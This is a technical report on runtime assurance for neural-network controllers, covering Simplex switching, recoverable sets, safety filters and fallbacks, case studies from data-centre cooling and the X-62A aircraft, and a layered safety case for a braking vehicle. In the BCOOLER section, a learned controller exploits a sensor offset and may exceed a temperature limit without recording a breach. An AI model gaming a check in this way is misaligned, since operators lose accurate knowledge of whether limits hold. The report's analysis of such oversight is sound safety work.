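To see that this is enough, suppose the sensor reads exactly 14.5 m at one check, when the true distance is 13.5 m. The network keeps control for one more period, and the vehicle coasts to a true distance of 13 m. At the next check the sensor reads 14 m, so the system takes control from the network. The vehicle travels another half metre before the brakes respond, which leaves exactly the 12.5 m it needs.

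Treating the speed as constant assumes that even the network's worst command would not speed the vehicle up. If the network could command an acceleration of 2 m/s² during those 100 ms, the vehicle would reach 10.2 m/s, and the fallback would have to engage at about 15 m. The 14.5 m figure is sound only if something outside the network, such as a speed limiter, keeps the vehicle from exceeding 10 m/s.

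A less cautious module tests the command the network has proposed. If the network is already braking at 3 m/s² and holds that command for the full 100 ms, the fallback can wait until about 13.7 m. Phan and colleagues describe three ways to run the test. The module can shrink the recoverable set by the most that any command could change the state in one step, which requires no knowledge of the proposed command. It can simulate one step with the proposed command, if the machine's next state is predictable. Or it can compute all the states the machine might reach in one step, which allows for uncertainty but takes more computation.

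### Computing the recoverable set

For the braking vehicle, a line of algebra gives the recoverable set. Most machines need a more general method.

One approach uses a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, like stored energy. If $V$ falls everywhere in the region $V \le c$ while the fallback is in control, a machine that starts in the region can't leave it. Engineers often choose $V(x) = x^\top P x$, with a matrix $P$ that makes the region an ellipse, and look for the largest $c$ that keeps the ellipse within the safety limits. The decision module then only has to calculate $V$ and compare it with $c$. But the true recoverable set is rarely an ellipse, so the module may switch much earlier than necessary.

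Reachability analysis tracks a set of starting states through time and computes an outer boundary around every state the machine could reach. If the brakes can decelerate the vehicle at between 3.5 and 4 m/s², it needs between 12.5 and 14.3 m to stop from 10 m/s, and the recoverable set has to be based on the larger distance. A simple shape, such as a box, drawn around a curved set includes states that the machine can't reach. The next step starts from those states too, so the boundary grows. This wrapping effect is conservative, but it can leave the recoverable set too small to be useful.

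The module can also simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that the machine ends up safe. This needs no stored set, but each simulation covers only one starting state and one set of assumptions about the machine. A simulation that updates the vehicle's position every 50 ms, using the speed at the end of each step, underestimates the stopping distance as 12.25 m instead of 12.5 m. More seriously, a simulation that covers only one second would accept a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s when it is 9 m from the obstacle, because the vehicle covers only 8 m in that second.

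*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two methods for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. It first finds an ellipse of small position and heading errors from which the fallback brings the robot back to the path at every curvature considered. It then divides the remaining states into cells and counts a cell as recoverable if the computed boundary stays within the 1 m limit and enters the ellipse within 3.5 seconds. The program splits any cell that fails and tests the smaller cells, up to a fixed depth. The calculation took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop.

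They repeat this for narrow ranges of path curvature and store a separate set of recoverable states for each. During operation, the module estimates which curvatures lie ahead and uses only the states that are recoverable for all of them. A robot on a gentle bend therefore isn't restricted by what could go wrong on a sharp one. However, the safety argument now depends on the curvature estimate, which comes from fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. A fit over many points can miss a sharp bend. Jäger and colleagues used 30 points on each side of the robot in their physical tests, to suppress noise, but only 5 in the idealised simulation.

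### Switching compared with filtering

A safety filter intervenes earlier than the Simplex module but changes each command less. If the network coasts towards the obstacle at 10 m/s, a filter with a gain of 1 per second starts to add gentle braking at 22.5 m, even without any margin for sensor error or delay. The Simplex module does not intervene until 14.5 m, when it brakes fully.

Sources disagree about which design is smoother. Jäger and colleagues criticise filters for chattering, because small changes in the state near a limit can repeatedly turn a constraint on and off. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters based on control barrier functions change the command smoothly. In the braking example, a distance error of 0.2 m changes the filter's required braking by 0.08 m/s² at a gain of 1, or by 0.4 m/s² at a gain of 5. Near its switching point, a Simplex module without a good rule for returning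 control could respond to the same error by alternating between coasting and braking at 4 m/s², which would be much worse than the filter's chattering.

A third design blends the two commands, with a weight $\sigma$ that rises from 0 to 1 as danger approaches:

$$u = (1-\sigma)\,u_{\text{policy}} + \sigma\,u_{\text{fallback}}$$

Mixing the network's command with the fallback's avoids sudden jumps, but a mixture of two sensible commands may not be sensible. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, their average steers straight into it. Jäger and colleagues also raise the concern that commands can cancel each other out.

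Switching has a clearer advantage in computing time, because the module can look up a stored set instead of solving an optimisation problem. Jäger and colleagues measured 81,749 decisions on the delivery robot, about 68 minutes of driving. The average decision took 0.028 ms and the longest observed took 4.13 ms, nearly 150 times the average but well within the 50 ms control period. If decision times are independent, decisions slower than 4.13 ms could still occur up to 2.6 times an hour, at 95% confidence. Jäger and colleagues leave a formal timing analysis to future work.

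Switching saves more time when the filter has many constraints, or when the command affects the machine in a way that a quadratic program can't represent. A filter with one constraint can use a breakpoint sweep, which is also fast.

### When control may return to the network

If the module returned control to the network as soon as the switching check passed, the network and the fallback could alternate every few periods. Phan and colleagues therefore make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for keeping it. As long as every state that satisfies the return rule would also pass the switching check, the choice of return rule affects only how well the machine performs.

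The simulated rover had a top speed of 0.8 m/s and needed up to 0.2 m to stop. The rule added 0.2 m of clearance, plus 1 cm for obstacles that protrude between the lines of sight of the rover's 32 sensors, so at top speed the fallback took over if the network's next command would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The network regained control only at a distance of 0.81 m. The rover covers the extra 0.4 m in five time steps at top speed, so the network could not trigger another handover immediately.

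This return rule means the fallback must also drive the vehicle away from a fixed obstacle after stopping, because holding the brakes does not increase the distance. The rover's fallback turned to a randomly chosen clear direction and drove until it had enough room. Unlike braking, driving away requires working sensors throughout.

Phan and colleagues' other rule simulates the network for several steps and returns control to it if the simulation triggers no handover. Jäger and colleagues wait until the robot is back in the central ellipse before returning control. All of these rules use the machine's state, which isn't enough if something else caused the handover. If a missed deadline triggered the fallback, 30 m of clear road doesn't show that the processor has recovered. The module should also require a run of on-time commands or of sensor readings that agree, and it should stop returning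 control after repeated handovers.

Periods of fallback control can be used to retrain the network. In 456 of 10,000 simulated trips, the rover's fallback took over, for about 16 seconds on average. During those periods, Phan and colleagues simulated what the network would have done and penalised any command that would have triggered a handover. They tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points before and after retraining. The number of runs that triggered the switching rule fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the results are little evidence of how the network would perform in new surroundings.

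The penalty was essential in a separate test on balancing a pendulum. Phan and colleagues trained networks without it while the fallback replaced every unrecoverable command, and used the replacements as training examples. When these networks later ran alone, they issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average, while networks trained with the penalty never issued one. A network can therefore come to depend on a fallback that corrects its mistakes without penalising them.

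Retraining in service leaves the recoverable set unchanged, but it makes the measured intervention rate out of date.

### What "deterministic" promises

Engineers often want the fallback to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs and internal state always produce the same output. This makes tests repeatable and lets investigators replay a failure from recorded data. But a trained network with fixed weights can be deterministic too, so determinism isn't what makes the fallback more trustworthy.

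Determinism doesn't make the fallback correct. A deterministic braking controller with a sign error releases the brakes every time it should apply them. Determinism also doesn't give the fallback enough authority over the machine. The command for full braking is the same on ice as on dry tarmac, but the tyres produce much less braking force on ice.

The model behind the switching rule can be wrong, just as the model behind a stored plan can. A switching point calculated for braking at 4 m/s² comes too late on a road that allows only 3 m/s², and every repeat of the test would end in the same collision.

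The case for trusting a fallback therefore depends on analysing its behaviour. Full braking is easy to analyse because it has one command and one outcome, but a fallback that has to steer, balance or fly is much harder.

### When stopping is not safe or not enough

An aircraft needs a fallback controller that can keep flying it. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average rate of that dive, the aircraft would have fallen another 900 feet if the system had taken over one second later.

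The normal controller here was a human, but the switching problem is the same. The recoverable set contains the states from which the roll and pull-up clear the ground. It depends on speed, attitude and terrain, so a single minimum height would be too low in a steep dive or needlessly high in level flight.

The aircraft still has to fly after the manoeuvre. If the fallback enters a loiter circle, it needs working attitude sensors, engine power and enough fuel to reach a runway. It also has to keep working for much longer than a braking controller. If a fallback fails once in 100,000 hours, its chance of failing is about 7 in a billion during a 2.5-second stop and 1 in 100,000 during an hour of loitering.

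Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas delivers insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and should keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. Its fallback turns the insulin pump off, which is always possible but can't remove insulin already delivered. The module therefore has to switch to the fallback while turning the pump off would still keep glucose above 4 mmol/L, which it checks by simulation.

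The network was deliberately undertrained for this test. It triggered a handover in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate comparison over 1,000 runs without the fallback, the original network always reached an unrecoverable state, and the retrained one never did. But the switching rule covers only low glucose. Leaving the pump off for long would let glucose rise, and the fallback cannot bring it down. A safety case for a real patient would need another response to high glucose.

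Some machines can continue in a degraded mode before they have to stop. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2025) tests this on a 6,000 kg wheeled robot (one passage gives 4,836 kg). A neural network converts the desired wheel speeds into motor speeds. If the difference between the desired and measured speed exceeds a limit, which settles at 0.02 m/s, the robot switches permanently to an adaptive controller that tolerates disturbances better but tracks less accurately. If the error then exceeds a wider limit of about 0.04 m/s, the robot shuts down.

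On a circular path with a radius of 6 m, the network stayed within its limit for 200 seconds. On an S-shaped path, Heydari Shahna and Mattila disturbed the robot after 82 seconds by raising the motor commands by 15%. The network exceeded its limit, the adaptive controller took over, and the robot continued along its path until the test ended at 180 seconds. This is good evidence that the first switch works on heavy machinery. None of the reported tests triggered the shutdown, so they don't show whether it works.

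The trigger also checks less than a recoverable set would. It measures only how well the wheels follow the desired speeds, so a robot driving accurately towards a pit would pass. The proof of stability holds only for disturbances that the motors are strong enough to counteract. Because the switch is permanent, the robot cannot alternate between controllers, but one brief disturbance reduces its accuracy for the rest of the session.

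### The cost of switching early

The margins used in conservative switching slow the braking vehicle only modestly, although critics object that taking control from the network while the machine is still safe wastes the performance that justified using a network. If the vehicle's sensor can first detect an obstacle at 20 m, the vehicle could travel at 12.6 m/s without any margins and still stop in time. With 1 m for sensor error and 100 ms for delay, it can travel at 11.9 m/s, about 6% slower.

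In this example, a poor approximation of the recoverable set lowers the top speed more than those margins do. If the designer used the straight-line headway rule instead of the true stopping distance, the top speed would fall to 8.9 m/s even without the margins. Calculating the set more accurately raises the top speed and, unlike removing the margins, doesn't make the vehicle less safe.

Any module has to switch to a fallback before the machine leaves the viability kernel, which Hobbs and colleagues define as the largest set of states that some permitted control could keep safe. A fallback that could keep the machine safe starting from any state in that set would let the network stay in control for as long as possible. No single simple fallback is likely to do that for a complicated machine, so Jäger and colleagues use several.

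Their robot has two fallbacks, both path-following controllers. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, and the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. The network may act as long as at least one fallback could recover from the predicted result of its action. During a recovery, the module can start with the slower fallback and switch to the faster one when the robot is in a suitable state.

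In the first simulations, the experimenters used a copy of a fallback as the normal controller and reversed the copy's steering for three seconds. They ran 1,000 trials with the slower fallback alone, 1,000 with the faster one alone and 1,000 with both, and the robot always stayed within its 1 m limit. When the module switched, the robot was on average 0.439 m from the path with both fallbacks available, compared with 0.406 m with only the slower one and 0.392 m with only the faster one. Adding a second fallback therefore let the normal controller take the robot about 8% to 12% farther from the path before the switch.

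In these trials, the module predicted only one control period ahead, and the simulated robot moved exactly as the model assumed. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray between 5 and 11 m from the path. Wheel slip and slow actuators, which the model left out, would both delay recovery. Jäger and colleagues made the module switch earlier by predicting further ahead:

| Prediction ahead, real robot | Slower fallback: violations / interventions | Faster fallback: violations / interventions | Both fallbacks: violations / interventions |
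|---|---|---|---|
| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 0 / 41 | 0 / 45 | 3 / 43 |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 0 / 25 | 0 / 21 | 0 / 24 |

With a prediction of half a second, only the arrangement designed to give the network more room broke the limit, and it did so when the module switched directly to the faster fallback. With a prediction of 0.75 seconds, there were no violations in 70 interventions, but even if all 70 are comparable and independent, that rules out only failure rates above about 4% per intervention. The experimenters also found this extra margin by trial, and the original proof doesn't cover it. Jäger and colleagues suggest including slip and actuator delay in the analysis instead.

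They then tested a neural network that had learned from recordings of manual driving. In three runs on an urban track, it needed three interventions in total, not counting those at the start and end of each route, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path. The module predicted 12 periods ahead, between the setting that had failed and the one that had not. The network needed little help, so these runs are weaker evidence about the fallbacks than the tests with deliberate faults.

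Another way to reduce wasted performance is to choose between the controllers by expected reward. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) does this with CALF-Wrapper, which uses a critic that predicts future reward and a fallback known to bring the system to a goal and keep it there. The learned policy acts when the critic's prediction exceeds the best accepted value so far by at least a fixed amount. Otherwise, the policy acts with a probability that shrinks over time, and the fallback acts in the remaining cases.

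If the critic's predictions have an upper limit, they can rise by that fixed amount only a finite number of times. The random choices also run out eventually, so from some point on only the fallback acts, and the machine reaches the goal. Reaching that point can take a long time, however. In the pendulum task, an episode lasts only 200 steps, the required rise is 0.0155 and the upper limit is zero. If the first prediction were −300, the policy could qualify more than 19,000 times.

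The method did well when Malaniya and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, with 100 trials for each combination of task and network. The table gives the average reward for three of the tasks, with the share of trials that ended at the goal in brackets. The CALF-Wrapper results use its "Guarded" setting, which favours the fallback.

| Task and network | Fallback alone | Network alone | CALF-Wrapper |
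|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, well trained | −373 (100%) | −341 (77%) | −203 (100%) |
| Cart and pole, well trained | −763 (100%) | −625 (92%) | −481 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle, well trained | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −498 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle, poorly trained | −660 (100%) | −5,824 (5%) | −1,889 (100%) |

With a well-trained network, the network and fallback together had a higher average reward than either controller alone in these tasks. With a poorly trained network, the combination still reached the goal but did much worse than the fallback alone. The machine also reached the goal in every trial with large random errors added to the critic's predictions, which fits the theory that the fallback guarantees this outcome.

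However, the guarantee covers where the machine ends up, not whether it hits anything on the way. Malaniya and colleagues state that CALF-Wrapper doesn't detect or prevent violations of safety limits, so it can't replace a Simplex module. A designer could put CALF-Wrapper inside such a module. The recoverable set would determine whether the network may act at all, and the critic would determine whether to use its command. On the braking vehicle, the critic's choice would apply only while the sensor reads at least 14.5 m.

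## What have real machines under learned control relied on?

Most of the experiments so far took place in simulators or on research robots. Learned controllers have also run larger machines, including data-centre cooling systems and a fighter aircraft. In these cases, engineers added the learned controller to a machine that already had a working controller, which they kept as the fallback.

### Google's data centres

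In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, who applied them by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the new system sent readings from thousands of sensors to the cloud, where neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It then chose the settings that minimised predicted energy use while satisfying a set of safety constraints.

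Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, which cover most of the layers in a safety case. The cloud software discarded actions whose effects the networks were unsure about, and checked the chosen action against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked the command against its own limits. Software monitored the plant continuously, and a breach triggered an automatic, smooth failover to a "neutral state". Conventional on-site rules served as the backup, and operators could take over at any time. The cloud and the site also stayed in constant communication.

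The local check probably adds the most to a safety case, because it could still stop a bad command if the cloud software had a fault. But Gamble and Gao don't explain whether the two checks used separate sensors. If the checks shared a temperature sensor that read too low, both could approve the same bad command. The failover also started only after a breach, so it relied on the plant tolerating brief breaches.

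Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. The improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range later, but a good record in the narrow range would be weak evidence of how the system would perform in the wider one. They call the system safe and dependable, but they don't report how often it breached a limit, it failed over or an operator took control.

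### Two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is much more open about what went wrong. The team's controller, BCOOLER, ran the chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning, at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The team worked with Trane Technologies, which supplied the building management system.

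BCOOLER had one minute to choose 12 settings in each five-minute period. It generated up to 100,000 combinations, all of which respected 59 limits on the commands themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted energy use and 24 constrained measurements, such as water temperatures, over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER kept a combination only if

$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

for every constrained measurement, where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction, $\sigma$ is how much they disagree, and $u$ is the limit. With a limit of 45 °F, it would accept a prediction of 44.6 °F with a spread of 0.3 °F, and reject the same prediction with a spread of 0.6 °F.

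The 59 command limits were certain to hold because the program could check them directly, but the other 24 depended on the networks' predictions being right. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a combination that only just passed would have a 16% chance of exceeding the limit. BCOOLER also explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times per day of operation on a live plant. It chose these actions at random from the permitted ones, favoring those that looked promising but uncertain.

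Some protection came from outside the networks. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change a command before passing it on. Hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run, because the plant could not switch a chiller on and off more than once every two hours and the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. Trane's existing rule-based controller was the fallback and took over automatically if BCOOLER breached a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, and it could resume control only after Trane flipped a switch.

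During some control periods, BCOOLER rejected every combination and had no action to send. Luo and colleagues traced this to conflicting constraints. The facility managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely, and some of the limits were too strict. Several times the rule-based controller took an action that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited, and the team relaxed those constraints. This was probably sensible for a cooling plant, but a safety case would need a reason for each change, because a limit that looks too strict may protect against something nobody has written down.

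#### The sensor that BCOOLER learned to correct

Luo and colleagues also found many of the sensor faults that a safety case has to cover in the plants, including missing data, stuck values, sudden jumps, physically impossible readings, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. Automatic checks caught many of these, but the team noticed others only through close monitoring or after BCOOLER had lost control of the plant.

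In one case, a chiller's own temperature sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced a reading of exactly 45 °F in the main pipe. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement because warmer water takes less energy to produce.

It is an improvement only if the main pipe's sensor was correct. If the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the water was really at 47 °F and BCOOLER had learned to exceed the limit by 2 °F without recording a breach. A safety case would need a third measurement to determine which sensor was wrong. In this plant, the water would only have been slightly warm, but the same behaviour could be dangerous in a chemical reactor.

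#### What the live tests measured

Each test lasted three months, with control alternating daily between BCOOLER and the rule-based controller. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It satisfied the measurement constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. This comparison is useful because a breach rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the old controller breached the same limits in similar weather.

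The tests still leave gaps in the safety evidence. Luo and colleagues do not report how many times the rule-based controller had to take over. They also excluded the two hours after each change of controller from their analysis, which makes the energy comparison fairer but omits data that would show whether a handover left the plant in a bad state. Because the team retrained the networks every day, three months of alternate days tested about 45 versions of the controller for about one day each.

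An ordinary accuracy test was also misleading. Early networks predicted past data well even though their predictions barely depended on the commands, because the rule-based controller had rarely varied its settings. Such predictions can't be used to distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones. Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. This became their main test for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

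*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this work as two field experiments rather than a broad rollout. It doesn't count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their algorithm as similar to that system's. The classification matters little for safety, because both systems use neural networks to predict the effects of commands and then search for a good command.

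### A fighter aircraft with safety trips

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. Learned agents flew it on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to The Aviationist, an aviation news site. Some agents flew combat beyond visual range and others flew dogfights, all against simulated opponents.

The dogfighting programme, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, later moved to a real F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an official account, reports 21 test flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from colliding.

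The agents could turn hard, roll and pitch the aircraft, but only within limits that a separate system enforced. The Air Current, another aviation news outlet, reports that this system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. The trips date from the late 1990s, and the school left them unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022.

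*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a hazard analysis from the Air Force Research Laboratory, confirms this architecture. It explains that experiments may use only part of the F-16's normal flight envelope, which leaves room for the pilot to recover. The smaller envelope serves the same purpose as the recoverable set in a Simplex design. The aircraft needs that room because recovery takes time. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that after a trip, "things still look like they're going bad initially", and then slowly improve.

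The analysis covers a planned test in which a learned agent would fly in formation with a human-flown aircraft. The test plan adds a safety filter in front of the trips and limits the test to daylight, good visibility and an altitude range that rules out hitting the ground. If other traffic came near, the safety pilot would take over. These restrictions remove several hazards without any software, but they limit what a successful test could show.

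Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the agent during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the agents may still have exceeded their limits, because an automatic trip would have disconnected them without the switch. Neither Kohler nor the open part of The Air Current's report gives the number of automatic trips or the hours flown.

### A safety filter in the air

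Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a safety filter on the same aircraft in September 2024, but with a human pilot instead of a learned agent (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). They believe it was the first flight of a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

Their filter, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. It takes the smallest safety margin $h$ found in the simulation and mixes the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup command's share is

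$$\lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how late the filter acts. With $\beta = 1$, the share is 5% at a margin of 3, 50% at 0.7 and 100% when the margin is gone. The calculation needs no optimisation solver.

The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. Guardrails kept the aircraft above the altitude floor, below the ceiling and out of the prohibited airspace. Singletary and colleagues report complete success, but the load on the aircraft briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. The filter had limited the commanded load correctly, but the aircraft overshot the command because the model of its actuators was too simple. Singletary and colleagues suggest setting the command limit slightly lower or using a better actuator model.

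The aircraft also bobbed up and down when a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because the backup command's share rose and fell repeatedly. A stronger response from the filter would reduce the bobbing but take more control away from the pilot.

A pilot who deliberately tries to break the limits probably tests a filter harder than a well-trained agent would. But a network might change its commands faster than a person can, or fail in ways a test pilot wouldn't think of. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already tested a different filter with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The filter prevented violations, but only in simulation, with a detailed model of the X-62.

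### The 2026 flights

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its own agents had flown the X-62A through simulated missile evasion in over 100 test points. The Aviationist notes that pilots could still disconnect the agent, and that it is unclear how the flights alternated with retraining.

The flights of April 2026 put a real sensor in the control loop. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had listed the lack of real-world sensors among the X-62's limitations. In the new tests, an infrared sensor tracked a T-38 jet and fed the data to a learned agent, which steered the X-62A to intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The Air Force and the company did not disclose the tests until 4 August (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with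 IRST Pod*, 2026).

A real sensor makes the tests much more relevant to actual use but also introduces faults that simulated target data leaves out. The announcement doesn't explain whether a second sensor checked the infrared track, or what the agent did when it lost the target. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* describes a human safety pilot as standard on all such flights. The pilot's eyesight may therefore have been the most independent check on the target's position.

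A parallel test programme that month put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. The Air Force release, which appears in full in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no results for those rules and doesn't make clear whether the agent flew under them. It therefore doesn't show whether a filter like Guardrails works when placed around a learned agent in flight.

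### A reactor controller on paper

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) outlines a proposed digital twin (a simulation kept in step with the real machine) for controlling a nuclear microreactor (a very small reactor). Learned models would propose actions, a rules engine would block any that broke a hard limit, and a validated physics model would make the final decision.

This design has not been deployed. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the company that develops GURU, describe several of the integrated mechanisms for reactor control as research targets. Their strongest results come from aerodynamic simulation and from tracking objects in orbit. Those results support dividing authority between learned and conventional software, but they include no record of operating a reactor.

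The design is attractive because it would never use the network's confidence in its answer to judge what is safe. The safety argument would then depend heavily on the physics model, which would have to match the reactor's behavior during faults, receive correct sensor data and finish its calculation in time.

### Minutes and seconds

The published evidence differs a good deal between the machines that have actually run under learned control.

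| | Google's data centres | Two commercial buildings | X-62A with learned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | On-site rules, or an operator | Existing rule-based controller | Automatic stabilisation, then a safety pilot |
| Published scale | Several sites, nine months of results | Two tests of three months each | 21 flights in the dogfighting programme; eight intercept flights in April 2026 |
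| Published safety results | A general statement that the system is safe | Constraint satisfaction compared with the old controller | No use of the pilots' switch in the dogfights |
| Missing from the reports above | Breaches, overrides and failovers | Number of handovers | Flight hours and automatic trips |

A slow machine gives its safety layers more time to act. BCOOLER had a minute to choose a command, while the braking vehicle's whole control period was 50 milliseconds. If BCOOLER failed to produce a command, the old controller could take over before the water temperature changed much, and an engineer could look into the cause. On the X-62A, the pilot can't be the first safeguard against every hazard, because with 1.1 seconds to a collision, they would have to notice the problem, understand it and act almost at once. The trips therefore disconnect the agent and stabilise the aircraft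 before the pilot takes over.

However, faults can be harder to notice in slow systems. A pilot feels a violent manoeuvre immediately, but an operator may have no reason to check a plant that is running slightly too warm.

### What a clean record can show

A record without accidents shows that the whole arrangement, including the people, worked in the conditions of the tests. It doesn't show which part did the work. Suppose an aircraft completes 21 flights without an accident, and consider two ways in which that could happen:

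- **No safety trip operates.** If the flights are comparable and independent, the bound for clean trials limits the chance that the agent causes a trip to about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The flights provide no evidence that the trips work.
- **The trips operate 40 times and recover the aircraft each time.** On the same assumptions, the trips fail in less than about 7% of cases. The agent, however, depends on them about twice per flight.

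Either record could appear in a press release as 21 safe flights. The first would support giving the agent a little more freedom, while the second would be a strong reason not to. A count of interventions is therefore more useful than another statement that nothing went wrong.

Near misses are useful for the same reason. The small overshoots in the Guardrails tests revealed an error in the actuator model, and BCOOLER's empty lists of commands revealed conflicting constraints. Neither caused an accident, so a report covering only accidents would have left out both.

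Operating hours are also evidence of safety, but they count fully only if the system stays the same. The dogfighting team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across its 21 flights, so evidence about the agents accumulated slowly at best. The safety trips did not change, and their record of more than two decades is probably the strongest evidence that the system is safe. But that record comes mostly from human pilots and conventional controllers, and a learned agent may approach the limits differently.

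The people on board are also part of the system being tested. The Aviationist suggests that the missile-evasion agent could be used in Vectis, Lockheed Martin's planned uncrewed combat aircraft. Vectis would have no safety pilot to take over after a safety trip, so its fallback would have to recover the aircraft and fly it home.

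## How do the layers combine into one argument, and what do standards ask for?

A vehicle without a safety pilot has nobody on board to compensate for a gap between its layers, so its safety case has to show that the layers work together. The small claim tree for the braking vehicle left the fallback undeveloped and did not quantify the risk. The results for each layer now make it possible to complete the tree.

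### The complete argument for the braking vehicle

The top claim, G1, is that the vehicle hits a fixed obstacle at most once in ten million hours of driving. It applies to a straight, level, dry road without other traffic, where a limiter outside the network keeps the vehicle's speed to 10 m/s or less.

A rescue is any case in which the network's own commands would lead to a collision unless another layer prevented it. The argument splits the target into two limits, using the figures from the discussion of testing. The network must need at most one rescue per thousand hours, and the other layers must fail in at most one rescue in ten thousand.

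| Layer | Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | G2: The vehicle detects every obstacle by 20 m and never overestimates its distance by more than 1 m | Tests on a surveyed track, with injected faults | Radar and lidar do not err together | A calibration wall in the wrong place |
| Policy | G3: The network needs at most one rescue per thousand hours | 3,000 hours of driving without a rescue | Future roads resemble the test roads | A retrained network |
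| Filter | G4: Its commands always leave room to stop, plus 2 m | A proof of persistent feasibility | The brakes deliver 4 m/s² | Worn brakes |
| Deadline monitor | G5: If no new command is ready after 40 ms, the fallback takes over | Timing analysis on the real processor, and tests with a frozen one | The bus delivers messages within 10 ms | An update that adds traffic to the bus |
| Fallback | G6: Full braking stops the vehicle before the obstacle | The calculated switching point, and braking tests | The brakes deliver 4 m/s² | Worn brakes |
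| Interlock | G7: The motor cannot drive while the fallback brakes | A relay test before every trip | The relay does not fail between tests | Relay contacts that weld shut |
| Connections | G8: Every alarm and every missing result reaches the decision module in time | Tests that cut each link in turn | The decision module is running | A dead link that looks like a quiet one |

The filter and the fallback depend on the same assumption about the brakes. A brake test before each trip would provide evidence for part of that assumption. The test needs little space, because good brakes stop the vehicle from 2 m/s in half a metre, but it can't detect an oily patch further along the road.

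The margins in different rows also have to agree. At 10 m/s, the fallback takes over at a reading of 14.5 m, which includes 2 m for sensor error and delay. The filter keeps the same 2 m in reserve, so every state it permits also passes the decision module's check. The fallback therefore acts only after something else has gone wrong. If the filter team cut its reserve to 1 m for a smoother ride, the fallback could take over from a filter that is working correctly.

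G2 has to hold for the whole trip, and a small error rate per reading may not be enough, because the risks add up over an hour's 72,000 readings. Wan and colleagues recommend a guarantee that covers every step of a run at once, together with a gate that makes no random choices or statistical tests of its own. The chance of a violation during the run is then at most

$$\Gamma + \eta$$

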